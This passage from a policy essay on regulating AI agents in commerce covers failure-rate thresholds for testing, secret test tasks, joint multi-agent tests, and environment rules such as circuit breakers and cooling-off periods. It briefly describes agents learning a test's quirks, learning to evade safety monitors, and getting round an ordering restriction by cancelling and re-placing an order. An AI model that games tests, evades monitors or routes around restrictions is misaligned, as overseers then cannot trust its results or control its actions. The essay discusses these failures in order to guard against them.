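Critics could fairly call the limit in the pharmacy example arbitrary, because no formula can settle what failure rate a regulator should accept. If the regulator accepted one wrong medicine every 100 days instead of every ten, the company would need 30,000 runs instead of 3,000. But a regulator that approves the agent without naming a limit has still accepted some failure rate, and nobody can challenge a rate that was never stated. A natural starting point is the error rate of the staff who place these orders now. The case for naming a limit is much weaker for rare catastrophes. To show that a failure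 occurs less than once in a million runs, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure, and a simulated catastrophe may not resemble a real one. Tests can provide warnings of such harms, but safety has to come mainly from restricting what the agents can do.

Developers may also train their agents to pass the tests. Patients benefit if an agent learns to respect restrictions on substitutes in every situation, but it is a problem if the agent learns the quirks of the test. A regulator can make that harder by keeping some tasks and partners secret and replacing them regularly. Reid and colleagues also advise developers not to use safety monitors' scores as training rewards, because agents may then learn to evade the monitors. Using scores to trigger reviews lowers the stakes, but companies would still gain by avoiding a review. The regulator should therefore also review a few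 companies at random, including some with excellent scores.

Competitors also seem unlikely to give one another the access that joint tests require. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data. That is encouraging, but all banks want to catch fraudsters, whereas sellers whose agents keep prices high have no shared interest in exposing this. A marketplace can make joint testing a condition of entry, and a government can require it by law. Sellers could use joint tests of pricing agents to learn one another's strategies, so an independent body should run the tests and give each seller only its own results and the overall outcome.

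The strongest objection is that rules on the shared environment may do more good than tests. In the pharmacy example, the ordering software could reject any confirmation whose product code differs from the one on a restricted order. This would block the failure for every supplier's agent, even during shortages, and the regulator would not have to estimate how often the agents fail.

Reid and colleagues describe several rules of this kind, including delays before a trade takes effect and circuit breakers that pause a market when too many agents act the same way at once. In their example, a purchasing agent has permission to spend $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to pay more than $10,000. A marketplace with a cooling-off period would give the owner time to cancel, whatever caused the agent's error.

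Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) point out in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* that shipping works in much the same way. Ships broadcast their identity and position and follow common rules for avoiding collisions, so nobody has to test every ship with every other ship. Goemans and colleagues likewise recommend identifiers, access limits and communication protocols for agents, alongside better multi-agent evaluations.

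Such rules still need testing, because agents may find ways around them. When the ordering software rejects a substitute, the supplier's agent might suggest cancelling the order and placing a new one without the restriction, and the hospital's agent might agree. A regulator that can run only a few tests should therefore put the rule in place first, then test the agents under shortages and see whether the wrong medicine still arrives.
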